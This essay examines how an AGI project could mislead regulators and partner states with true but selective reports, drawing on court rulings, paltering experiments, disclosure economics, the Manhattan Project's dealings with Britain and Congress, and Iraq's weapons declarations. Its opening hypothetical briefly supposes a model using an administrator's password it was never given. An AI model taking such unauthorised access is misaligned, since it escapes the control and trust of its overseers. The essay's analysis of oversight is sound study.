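# Selective and Technically True Disclosure by an AGI Project to Its Overseers

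## How a true report can mislead

Selective disclosure is the practice of reporting some relevant facts and withholding others so that the reader draws a wrong conclusion. Unlike a lie, it may consist entirely of true statements. Investors have long accused companies of it, and courts and weapons inspectors have accused governments. An AGI project can do the same. Here, an AGI project is any private, national or multinational organisation that is building artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual work at human level or above). An overseer is any regulator, legislature, court, board or partner state with a right to information from the project so that it can judge or restrain it. A partner state is a government that belongs to or supports the project but does not run it. Overseers rely on the project for much of what they know about it.

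Suppose a project owes its partner states a report every quarter, and everything in its September report is true. The staff write that six tests of the newest model for dangerous capabilities came out negative, but they ran ten, and the other four came out positive. They write that they recorded no security incident. In August the model used an administrator's password that nobody had given it, but the project recorded this as a "configuration fault", a category outside its definition of a security incident. The staff describe the model as it stood on 30 September, and a much stronger one finished training on 2 October. They also attach the complete logs, which run to 40,000 pages and include the password episode on page 31,207.

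Leaving out the four positive tests is omission. Filing the password under "configuration fault" is framing, which means choosing the category, definition, comparison or date that makes true facts look better or worse. The cut-off of 30 September may also be framing, or it may just be the end of the quarter, and an outsider can't tell which. The logs are an example of burying in volume, which means supplying so much material that the overseer is unlikely to find the part that matters.

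Everything stated in the September report is correct, but the report is not complete, because it leaves out information that had to be reported. An overseer can check that a report is correct by asking for the evidence behind each line, but there is no line to check for something that was left out. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with disclosures of AI training data. An outsider has some means of testing whether the samples a developer disclosed were really used in training. Testing whether the developer disclosed all of the data is much harder, and the paper calls it very difficult for anyone who does not already know which pieces of data to test for.

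Completeness is not enough by itself either, since the 40,000 pages of logs are complete. Shen and colleagues cite Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who argue that mandatory disclosure floods people with information that most of them find neither comprehensible nor useful. A rule that requires a project to disclose everything, but not to organize it or emphasize what matters, gives the project a lawful way to hide things.

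### The law on true but misleading statements

In 1966 the film producer Samuel Bronston testified under oath at a bankruptcy hearing about his company's assets. A lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and Bronston truthfully answered no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had any. Bronston replied, also truthfully, that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. He did not mention the personal account in Geneva that he had kept for nearly five years and had drawn cheques on as recently as 1964. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) because the perjury statute covers what a witness states without believing it, not what a true answer merely implies. The Court allowed that the answers may have been "shrewdly calculated to evade", but considered it the lawyer's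 job to notice that Bronston had answered a different question and to ask again.

This is the literal-truth defence, and it has limits. The trial judge had given the jury the example of a person who enters a store fifty times in a day and, when asked how often, answers five. The Supreme Court doubted that this answer was even technically true, because the truth of an answer depends on the question. An overseer who asks "how many tests did you begin?" leaves much less room for a misleading but true answer than one who asks how testing is going. In a footnote, the Court also distinguished fraud from testimony. Under cross-examination, counsel and the judge largely control what comes out. In fraud, the speaker selects and arranges the facts, so the law goes further in punishing false impressions built from true statements. A quarterly report is much closer to the second situation, because the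 project chooses what goes in it.

The wording of a statute can override that reasoning, however. Patrick Thompson, a former Chicago alderman, had taken three loans totalling $219,000 from a bank that later failed. He told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which had taken over collecting the bank's debts, that he had borrowed $110,000, and did not disclose the rest (The Federal Docket, 2025). An appeals court upheld his conviction for making a false statement to influence the agency. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a ban on "any false statement" does not cover statements that are misleading but not false, and sent the case back (SCOTUSblog, *Thompson v. United States*, 2025). So a reporting law that forbids only false statements may not cover the September report.

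Other laws reach further through the half-truth rule, which covers true statements that mislead because they leave out a needed qualification. The leading modern case is *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). Yarushka Rivera, a teenager in Massachusetts, died of a seizure after treatment at a mental health clinic, and her parents later learned that only one of the five professionals who had treated her was properly licensed. The clinic had billed Medicaid, the public insurance programme, using codes for services such as individual therapy and identification numbers for jobs such as clinical social worker. The Supreme Court assumed for the appeal that the allegations were true and held that such claims could count as fraud. Anyone who read the codes would assume that the clinic met basic staffing rules, and the clinic had not disclosed that it was breaking them.

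In one of two older examples the Court borrowed, a man selling land tells the buyer about two roads that the city may build nearby but leaves out a third that might cut the property in half. In the other, an applicant for a college job lists earlier posts and then "retirement", which was a prison term for a $12 million bank fraud. Universal Health had argued that a partial statement misleads only if it discloses some of the bad news and holds back the rest. The Court rejected this in *Escobar*, saying that a statement containing only favourable matters can be as false as an outright lie. A report of six negative tests that leaves out four positive ones seems to fit that description closely.

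*Escobar* also required materiality, which in general terms means that a fact is important enough that a reasonable overseer would want it. The Court called its version of this test demanding. A supplier of guns should know that the government wants them to shoot, even if the contract does not say so. But if a contract required American-made staplers, using foreign ones would not make every invoice fraudulent. If the government pays in full despite knowing of a violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation was not material. By the same logic, a partner state that learns of omissions and keeps approving the project's reports without complaint weakens its own later case.

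None of this helps much against a pure omission, which is saying nothing at all on a matter. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored liquids, including a fuel oil with a sulphur content of close to 3%. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule capping sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced a drop in the storage that customers had contracted for, and its share price fell by 41%. An investor sued, arguing that securities regulations require companies to report known trends that are likely to affect their revenue. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024) the Supreme Court held that breaching that duty was not enough to violate Rule 10b-5(b), the anti-fraud rule on which the investor relied. The rule covers an omission only if it makes "statements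 made" misleading, and in a pure omission there is no such statement.

Macquarie's investors could not sue under the rule over silence alone, but the Securities and Exchange Commission can still prosecute a company for failing to report what the regulations require, and private investors can sue if they can find a statement that the silence made misleading. The Court also contrasted the rule with section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, in which Congress created liability for omitting a required fact from a registration statement.

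A more recent ruling makes vagueness attractive. In January 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an investors' suit against Alliance Data Systems. According to *Sixth Circuit Clarifies When ‘Half Truths’ Are Actionable* (2026), the judges held that a statement cannot be a misleading half-truth when it and the omitted fact operate on different "levels of generality". If other courts follow and apply the idea beyond securities, a project that writes "we test our models rigorously" would run less legal risk than one that reports six negative results, even though it has told its overseer less. All these rulings concern omitted facts, so they offer little help with a fact that is disclosed on page 31,207.

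### How speakers and listeners judge it

There is experimental evidence on whether people who write such a report think of it as deception. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Its opening example is Bill Clinton's answer in January 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The answer was accurate because it was in the present tense and the relationship had ended months before.

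People seem to prefer paltering to lying, even when the palter is less likely to work. In one experiment, 550 online participants imagined selling a car to a buyer who asked whether it had ever had problems. The car had twice failed to start. Some participants could choose between the truth and a flat lie, others between the truth and a palter (the car drives smoothly and started last week in the cold). The chance of a sale and a bonus was 80% with the lie, 60% with the palter and 30% with the truth. Of those who could lie, 55% did, while 71% of those who could palter did so.

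A true statement can mislead people about as effectively as a lie. Rogers and colleagues had 80 students negotiate face to face over a piece of land. The buyers, whom the researchers had trained, planned to develop it commercially, which would make it worth far more. When the buyer admitted this, sellers would accept $53.6 million on average, compared with $45.2 million when the buyer lied. When the buyer instead said truthfully that "we have only ever developed residential property before", the average was $46.5 million, which was not significantly different from the result of lying. Sellers who then learned the truth rated the honesty of buyers who had made the true but misleading remark at 2.98 out of 7 and that of buyers who had lied at 2.32, which was also not a significant difference.

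People who palter, or mislead with true statements, judge their conduct less harshly than the people they deceive. In a study with 258 participants, those playing a car seller who paltered rated their own ethics at 3.42 on a seven-point scale, while those playing the deceived buyer rated the same conduct at 2.49. The gap was wider when 98 pairs negotiated over land in an online chat. Buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0, while the sellers, once they knew about the paltering, rated it at 2.8. Of the buyers instructed to answer honestly, 20% paltered anyway. In a final experiment, participants who imagined being a seller and paltering in reply to a direct question about the engine rated themselves lower (2.74) than those who imagined volunteering the same words (3.41).

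Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course. 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, against 21% who said they lied outright. That figure deserves less weight because co-author Francesca Gino later faced findings of research misconduct over other papers. She disputes those findings. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where collaborators state who gathered which data, three of her four co-authors say she helped collect data for this survey but not for any of the experiments, and the fourth does not know.

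These results come from used-car and land deals, which differ from a safety report that a dozen people draft and a lawyer edits. Still, they suggest that someone who writes a misleading report may sincerely regard it as honest, so an overseer's false belief does not prove that anyone intended to mislead. They also suggest that direct questions do some good even before anyone checks the answers, because evading a question feels worse than volunteering a flattering fact.

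### The unravelling argument

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument that selective disclosure by sellers to buyers ought to defeat itself. The argument is easy to apply to safety.

Suppose there are many AGI projects, each with a safety score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A project can prove its score or keep quiet about it, but cannot fake it, and every project wants readers to think its score is as high as possible. Readers who know nothing more assume that a silent project scores 50, the average, so every project above 50 does better by disclosing. Once those projects have disclosed, the silent ones all score between 0 and 50, so readers assume 25. Projects between 25 and 50 then want to disclose too, and the assumed score falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on, until every project has disclosed except perhaps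 one with a score of zero, which gains nothing either way. (The rounds only illustrate the logic. In the formal model, everyone reasons it through at once.) If this held in practice, overseers would hardly need a duty of completeness, because they could treat every silence as the worst possible news and projects would tell them everything.

Overseers can reliably treat silence as bad news only if disclosure has no drawbacks for the project and they are suspicious enough of what is withheld. For an AGI project, disclosure often does have drawbacks, since a detailed test result may reveal how the model works or how to misuse it. This gives projects a legitimate reason for secrecy, which those with bad results can use as an excuse. Readers may also be too trusting. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested a simple disclosure game in the laboratory. Senders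 disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least when they got no repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act.

The most damaging exception for oversight comes from Dye (1985). *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* examines why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to release. A manager who stays silent may have no information. If readers cannot tell whether a project is hiding a score or never measured it, silence no longer implies the worst, and a project with a poor score can pass for one that has none.

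Suppose, in the example with scores from 0 to 100, that readers think any given project has a three-in-four chance of having measured its score. Unravelling now stops at 33.3. A quarter of all projects have no score, and their true safety averages 50. Another quarter (a third of the three-quarters that did measure) have scores below 33.3, which average 16.7. These two groups together average 33.3, so a project with exactly that score does equally well by disclosing it or staying silent, and every project with a lower score stays silent. The effect fades slowly as readers grow more certain. Even if they are 99% sure that a project has measured its score, projects that score below about 9 stay silent, and overseers most need to find those projects.

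Dye's later model, *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, shows that the score below which firms withhold falls as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information. An overseer therefore gains from learning that a result exists, even without seeing it. This is the reasoning behind a test register, a list of every evaluation begun on a model.

### Ten tests, six reported

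The September report poses a harder problem for the partner states than silence would, because it gives them six results and no reason to suspect that others were left out.

Say that before any testing they put the chance that the model is dangerous at 50%. Each test comes out positive with probability 0.4 if the model is dangerous and 0.05 if it is safe, and the tests are independent of one another. A negative result then has probability 0.6 if the model is dangerous and 0.95 if it is safe, so each negative multiplies the odds of danger by 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. Each positive multiplies them by 0.4/0.05, which is 8. Starting from odds of 1 to 1:

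- Six negatives alone: 0.63⁶ ≈ 0.063, so the odds are 0.063 to 1 and the probability of danger is about 6%.
- All ten results: 8⁴ × 0.063 ≈ 260, so the odds are 260 to 1 and the probability of danger is about 99.6%.

Without a report, the partner states would have stayed at 50%. The true report moved them to 6%, far in the wrong direction, and their only reasoning error was about the number of tests.

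General suspicion does little to correct a selective report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the project ran ten tests and left out every positive, and otherwise believes that it ran six and reported them all. On seeing six negatives, this reader puts the probability of danger at about 9%. A reader who gives the two possibilities even odds puts it at about 29%. But a reader who knows that the project ran ten tests and would have reported any negative can work out that the missing four were positive, and puts it at 99.6%. Real tests overlap and sometimes crash, so actual figures would be less extreme. The number of tests begun would still be one of the most informative facts a report could include, but under most reporting habits nobody thinks to include it.

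### Practices that begin before the report

In the cases so far, the project has had the facts and chosen which to pass on. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) also covers the earlier stage, when a company decides what to research. It draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice by which AI companies could impede the understanding of risk. Information generation concerns what research a company does and how. Information visibility concerns control over who sees the results, inside and outside the company. Perceived credibility concerns how far people trust the evidence and how they interpret it. Information acknowledgment concerns avoiding or limiting recognition that a risk exists.

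Withholding the four positive tests belongs under visibility. Framing falls partly under credibility, as it would if the project had reported the four tests but called them experimental and unreliable. Acknowledgment would cover a manager who asks staff not to write down what the results mean, so that an overseer has no document to demand. A duty of completeness works least well against generation, because a project that expects a test to go badly can decline to run it and still submit a report that is correct and, on most definitions, complete. An overseer cannot tell Dye's uninformed manager from the strategically ignorant one, and in this case both hold the same information. Ezell and Bucknall set out seven categories of policy option, including moving risk assessment outside the company, limiting confidentiality and protecting whistleblowers. Their option of making experiments compulsory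 applies most directly to a test nobody ran.

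## The atomic bomb project, Britain and the US Congress, 1942 to 1947

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, owed information about its work to Britain, its partner, and to the US Congress, which funded it. Britain had exchanged research with the Americans since early in the war, and a British study had persuaded them that a bomb was feasible. The project at first openly refused Britain part of what it wanted, then later promised it a limited exchange. It told most of Congress nothing, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that conflicted with promises to Britain it didn't know about.

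### Only what Britain could use in the war

In December 1942 the Army was taking over the project, and work was shifting from research to building plants. The committee in charge proposed new terms for Britain in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (National Security Archive, 1942). The committee's chairman, the engineer Vannevar Bush, sent the report on 15 December to the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army's Chief of Staff. Bush wrote that the two countries had until then exchanged all their science. He argued that allies presumably share military secrets only to win the war they are both fighting. The British had said they would build no production plants during the war, so knowing how to build one could not help them fight it.

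Bush set out three plans: stop all exchange, exchange everything, or exchange information "only to the extent that it can be used now by the recipient". The committee recommended the third, which it spelled out for each part of the work:

- Electromagnetic separation of uranium: no exchange, because the British were not working on it.
- Separation by gaseous diffusion: unrestricted exchange between the American firms designing and building the plant and the British working on the same problem.
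- Plutonium (an explosive made in reactors) and heavy water (used in some reactors): scientific research only, and no plant designs.
- Bomb design: no exchange.

Restricting the exchange with Britain would tighten secrecy, but Bush was frank with his superiors about the drawbacks. Canada might hold back heavy water or uranium ore, and the Americans might lose the help of a strong research team that was moving from England to Canada. He judged that even a complete stop to the exchange would slow the project without crippling it. He also thought it would not be unfair to the British, though he conceded that nobody could say which side had borrowed more on diffusion.

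Roosevelt accepted the restriction that month, and on 28 December, according to *The Manhattan Project*, he approved building full-scale plants. In a telegram of 16 February, printed by the State Department's Office of the Historian (1943), Churchill complained to Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins that the War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". The refusal was hard on an ally, but it was open, so the British knew what they were not getting and could protest, which they did for the next six months.

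A less straightforward passage in Bush's report concerns letters he had exchanged with Sir John Anderson, the minister who headed the British effort, about relations after the war. Bush assured his superiors that the letters were deliberately written not to commit the United States in any way, but Anderson could judge the American position only from the letters themselves.

### The Quebec Agreement

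Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute on 19 August 1943 by signing the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or pass information to third parties without consent. The President would set the terms on which Britain shared in any commercial benefits after the war. The fifth article dealt with information, and it gave different people different rights:

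- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Its members and their immediate technical advisers would have "complete interchange" on all sections of the project.
- In scientific research and development there would be "full and effective interchange" between people in the two countries "engaged in the same sections of the field".
- For the design, construction and operation of large plants, there would be whatever ad hoc arrangements seemed necessary or desirable to finish the bomb as early as possible, subject to the committee's approval.

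Under the promise about research, British physicists could learn what the Americans knew about a section only if they were working on that section themselves. Suppose the project has ten sections and gives the partner's scientists work on four. The partner may learn everything about those four and, through this clause, nothing about the other six, without anyone breaking the agreement. The project can withhold information about more of the work without refusing a request, by not assigning the partner's scientists to it. The Manhattan Project already practised compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information his or her own task required. This was a security measure, but under this clause it also determined how much an allied government could claim.

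The same clause would suit an AGI project that wanted its partners to help with safety testing without learning how it trained its models. A template clause for partner states would have to tie their rights to the whole programme, whatever share of the work they do.

Britain could receive a plant design only if sharing it would speed up the wartime bomb, so a design it wanted for later use did not qualify.

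There are two reasons to doubt that the agreement was a trick. Its limits were in the text that Churchill signed, and Bush recalled in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* that he and Anderson had worked out the terms of exchange from a memorandum by Churchill. The Policy Committee's right to know about every section was also a real safeguard on paper, and the committee had to agree on the division of work. But its membership was lopsided. The Americans were the Secretary of War, Bush and Bush's deputy James Conant, who knew the project from inside. The British were a field marshal and a politician, who would have needed their advisers even to know what to ask.

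Roosevelt did not keep his own side well informed either. TimeGhost's *America at war! (1941--)* reproduces a memorandum of 23 August 1943, four days after the signing, in which Bush was still waiting for the President's instructions on exchange with Britain.

### What the British saw

R. Gordon Arneson, who had access to the War Department's atomic files in 1945, says in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990) that Britain sent at least two dozen of its best scientists to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the project in Canada. The Americans did not admit them to the plutonium work at the Chicago laboratory or to the reactors at Hanford that produced plutonium. Arneson's account is more specific than the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an overview that says in passing that British scientists went to every facility.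 His account also fits Britain's postwar request for help with plutonium plants.

The agreement widened the exchange. In December 1942 Bush's committee had wanted to share nothing on bomb design, but after the agreement British scientists were working on it. Even so, General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, controlled the exchange even when he had to carry out the decisions made at Quebec, his biographer Robert Norris writes in a comment on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012).

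Los Alamos designed a plutonium bomb as well as a uranium one, so British scientists there could learn how to use plutonium without learning how to produce it on a large scale. That would explain why an American senator was astonished to learn in 1947 that the British knew how to make a bomb, while Arneson recalled that they had only "bits and pieces" of the engineering. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, reports that in early 1947 the British diplomat Roger Makins told Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, that Britain could manage without the American data, but that having it would save time, money and effort on problems the Americans had already solved.

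Groves let slip to Mark Oliphant, a physicist on the British side, that the United States planned to keep much of the research secret after the war. Oliphant reported this to London. According to Australia's Science Channel (2018), his message caused a discreet furore there, partly directed at keeping him quiet.

The leaders were promising something different in writing. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), agreed at Hyde Park on 19 September 1944, says that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides ended it. Arneson told Johnson that a naval officer filed the only American copy of the Quebec Agreement among navy papers because he thought "tube alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, meant torpedo tubes. The story can't be true of that agreement, since the Secretary of War sat on the committee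 it created, but it fits the Hyde Park paper better. If that was the paper misfiled, officials lacked the record of a presidential promise because of a filing error and got a copy only by asking the British, which is a small example of what partners can learn by comparing documents.

In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed another short paper, promising "full and effective cooperation". It reused wording from the Quebec Agreement but dropped the limit to people working on the same sections. Arneson's *Background information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* records the quarrel that followed. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own projects during the war and now had a right to information for its new programme. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it meant helping to build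 a plutonium plant. Both men may have been sincere, since the paper was vague enough to support either reading.

### Why the project held back

Fear of leaks was reasonable. The Manhattan Project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations (Aftergood, 2014). Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom Britain sent to Los Alamos, was passing bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, though the Americans did not learn this until 1950. A wider exchange would probably have given him more to pass on.

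The commercial motive is harder to justify as wartime secrecy. According to Arneson, Bush was particularly concerned that the United States should not help Britain's economic development after the war. Arneson thought this position "a little cranky", given Britain's ruined economy and greater need for nuclear power. But the British could see this motive too, because the agreement has a clause about it.

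### How Congress paid

The report of December 1942 put the cost at about $400 million. The project had already received $85 million from construction funds controlled by the Army's Chief of Engineers, and Bush's committee wanted the President to ask Congress for at least $315 million more in early 1943. The project eventually cost more than $2 billion.

Patterson (1945), a memorandum by Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson, explains that the War Department funded the project from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and from a heading called "Expediting Production". In secret sessions with a House subcommittee, officials mentioned the project "in a general way" and said it was the reason these two requests were so large. Patterson and General Marshall, the Chief of Staff, testified off the record. Secretary of War Henry Stimson also briefed three or four congressional leaders, who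 promised secrecy.

Other members knew much less. In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million without realising what it was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* says that the leaders told colleagues the money was for the war effort and was not to be questioned. Harry Truman, then a senator, asked about the unexplained spending, but Stimson persuaded him to drop his inquiry.

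Truman at least knew he had been refused, while members who voted for "Expediting Production" had no warning that anything was being withheld. The label was true but concealed the largest item under it, which makes it a case of framing. There was a strong wartime argument for concealing it, and the leaders of Congress had accepted that argument. But their briefings covered the weapon and its cost, not what Roosevelt had promised Britain in return for its help.

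### The Act of 1946

After the war, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a bill to move the project from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, notes that the bill originally offered the prospect of some international exchange of scientific information. The Act that Truman signed on 1 August 1946 was much stricter. It created a category of "restricted data", which covered atomic weapons, their materials and the production of power, and it barred the exchange of information on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The Hyde Park paper had promised collaboration on those same uses, but legislators voted without knowing about either wartime agreement.

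Officials who did know about the agreements had a reason for silence unrelated to the war. In April 1946, with the bill still before Congress, the American members of the Policy Committee told the British that any arrangement replacing the Quebec Agreement would have to be reported to the United Nations under its Charter. They feared that publicity would damage the UN talks on international control of atomic energy, so they may not have wanted to discuss the agreements. The record shows only that they did not disclose the agreements, not that they kept quiet so that the Act would pass.

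In Hansard (1951), the record of the British Parliament, an MP recalls giving certain details of the Quebec Agreement in a public speech on 30 October 1945, nine months before Truman signed the Act. Congress evidently did not notice the speech.

The University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954* reports that Churchill came to believe the Act passed because Washington was unaware of the wartime cooperation. He may have been too hopeful, because when leading members of Congress did find out, they were angry about how much Roosevelt had conceded.

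### Congress finds out

The Act that conflicted with the agreements also helped to expose them. The first report of the Atomic Energy Commission (1947) cites section 15, which required the Commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". On 29 January 1947 the commissioners told Makins that they would soon have to reveal the wartime agreements on raw materials. One of them, Lewis Strauss, read him parts of the Act to show that it required disclosure. Even so, more than three months passed before the committee was told.

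The subject came up on 5 May 1947, at a closed session on the country's atomic plants. According to Hewlett and Duncan, a commissioner warned that the plants could not keep running on American and Canadian uranium ore alone and needed ore from the Belgian Congo, and the committee then learned that half of the Congo ore was going to Britain. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, urged the members to ask the State Department for the full details.

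Acheson gave them the details on 12 May. Members of Congress heard for the first time that the United States had agreed not to use the bomb without British consent. Britain had given its consent for Japan on 4 July 1945. Bourke Hickenlooper, the committee's chairman, and Arthur Vandenberg, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, were outraged. Arneson recalled that several members walked out, though he was then working on the UN talks and may have heard this second-hand. In August Hickenlooper wrote to the Secretary of State that the agreement was "intolerable". Both senators wanted Britain to give up its share of the ore in return for American financial aid.

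The State Department kept aid separate but negotiated an end to the consent clause and a larger share of the ore. On 7 January 1948 the three governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a *modus vivendi*, an informal understanding recorded in the Policy Committee's minutes. Robert Lovett, Acheson's successor, presented it to the joint committee two weeks later. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, contrasted it with the "mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war and was glad that the committee's members now knew the American position, "as was not formerly the case". He explained that a modus vivendi did not need the Senate's approval. Because the negotiators had chosen to put it in the minutes, the governments also did not have to register it with the United Nations, which kept the facts from the UN even though Congress now had them.

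The Act remained in force after the agreement ended. In October 1952, Churchill told Parliament that the Act still prevented full technical cooperation, even after an amendment the previous year (Hansard, 1952). His government published the text of the Quebec Agreement in 1954.

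## Iraq's weapons declarations to United Nations inspectors, 1991 to 2003

On 3 April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 687, which ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and every missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The resolution gave Iraq 15 days to declare what it had and where. Inspectors from a new body, the UN Special Commission, would check the declaration and then supervise the destruction of the weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the same task for Iraq's nuclear work. Iraq replied on time, on 18 April. It declared chemical weapons and some missiles, secretly kept two-thirds of its working missiles, and denied having any biological weapons.

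In August the Council passed Resolution 707, which demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of all the programmes. Over the next six years Iraq submitted five documents under that name on biological weapons alone, and the inspectors accepted none of them as complete.

Much of what Iraq declared was false, so its officials went further than the officials who hid the bomb project under "Expediting Production". But the inspectors had the same problem as any overseer with an incomplete report, and they left an unusually detailed record of how they tried to solve it.

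### Five final disclosures

In its closing report, which reached the Council with the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), the Commission compared Iraq's biological declarations with what it learned later:

- **18 April 1991:** Iraq had no biological weapons. By its own later account, it had 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads filled with biological agents at the time.
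- **August 1991:** Iraq had done some military research on three bacteria at a single site and had stopped in August 1990.
- **May 1992:** The first full disclosure repeated this. It described Al-Hakam, Iraq's main factory for anthrax, as unconnected with weapons.
- **March 1995:** The second disclosure added almost nothing.
- **4 August 1995:** The third admitted large-scale production of anthrax and botulinum toxin, but denied any attempt to put them into weapons. Iraq withdrew it 13 days later.
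- **June 1996 and September 1997:** The fourth and fifth admitted the weapons. Panels of international experts found both badly deficient, and the fifth contained almost nothing that was not in the fourth.

The Commission acknowledged that Iraq had volunteered some facts but concluded that Iraq generally released information only in response to something the inspectors already knew. If so, a longer disclosure mainly reflected how much the inspectors had found out.

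In *A Factual Report about Iraq's Implementation of its obligations*, by contrast, Iraq described its June 1996 disclosure as the product of nearly a year of meetings, with drafts that took account of all the Commission's comments.

### The growth medium

Laboratories grow bacteria in a nutrient mixture called growth medium. Hospitals use small amounts to identify infections, while a weapons factory needs tonnes. In late 1994 the inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported a very large quantity in 1988. According to the news agency JTA, the inspectors wrote to a handful of governments that December to ask about sales of biological materials, and Israel reportedly supplied papers documenting the sale of 10 tons by a British company, Oxoid. Suppliers' records were a good cross-check on Iraq's declarations because Iraq could neither select nor edit them.

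With the imports established, the inspectors could draw up a material balance, which compares what came in with what is declared, so that a gap shows something unreported. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995) reports that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988 and that about 22 tonnes were still in store, which left some 17 tonnes missing.

Iraq said it had bought the medium for hospital laboratories and had ordered far too much by mistake. By its own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for four to five years. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, whereas hospitals normally receive packages of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening.

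Iraq said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. None had gone to the Baghdad region, where there were no riots. Iraq produced documents to show some of the deliveries, then admitted that it had "recreated" the documents.

The inspectors had other evidence. A supplier confirmed that Iraq had tried to order anthrax strains well suited to weapons. Iraq had bought a dryer that could produce particles of the right size for spreading biological agents. It had designed Al-Hakam, supposedly an animal feed plant, with expensive air filters of the kind that laboratories use for infectious material. Even so, the Commission wrote only of a "high risk" that Iraq had used some of these purchases to produce agents for weapons. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin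 in bulk. The Commission later concluded that Iraq admitted this because it had failed to account for the growth medium.

### The defection of Hussein Kamel

Iraq still denied putting the agents into weapons, and was threatening to end all cooperation on 31 August unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions. On 7 August General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan.

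The United Nations' second *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995) describes what followed. Within a week Iraq dropped its threat, accused Kamel of hiding information without the leadership's knowledge, and invited the inspectors back. On 17 August Iraqi officials told them that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the war. Three days later, as the inspectors prepared to leave the country, an Iraqi general asked them to stop at a farm that he said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house they found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, along with videotapes, computer disks and banned weapon parts.

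The documents also contradicted Iraq's declarations in other fields. In March 1995 Iraq had described its work on the nerve agent VX as a laboratory project that began in 1987 and ended in failure the following year. The inspectors now concluded that Iraq had produced VX on an industrial scale, in a programme that ran from at least May 1985 to December 1990.

The cache was large but selective. Most of it concerned nuclear work, and it included no records from the Ministry of Defence or the headquarters of the military industries. The Commission later put the total at more than a million pages. About 200 of the documents concerned biology, and many of those were reprints from foreign scientific journals. After four years of denials, a disclosure this large could easily mislead an overseer into thinking it was candid.

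On 20 June, seven weeks before Kamel left, the Commission reported that it had a good overall picture of the missile and chemical programmes. It added that the remaining uncertainties did not fit a pattern of concealment, according to vLex's *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. The Commission later had to revise such conclusions, which it said it had generally reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

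### Accounts that balanced too well

A material balance works only if some of the numbers come from someone other than the reporter. Iraq declared that it had secretly destroyed 89 long-range missiles in the summer of 1991. In 1995 the inspectors concluded that it had destroyed 83, and that it had apparently inflated the count to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles.

Iraq's fifth biological disclosure included a balance for the growth medium. The first four columns of figures below are Iraq's, in kilograms, and the last is the minimum amount that the Commission could not account for.

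| Medium | Acquired | Used for weapons agents | Lost or wasted | Left in 1991 | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
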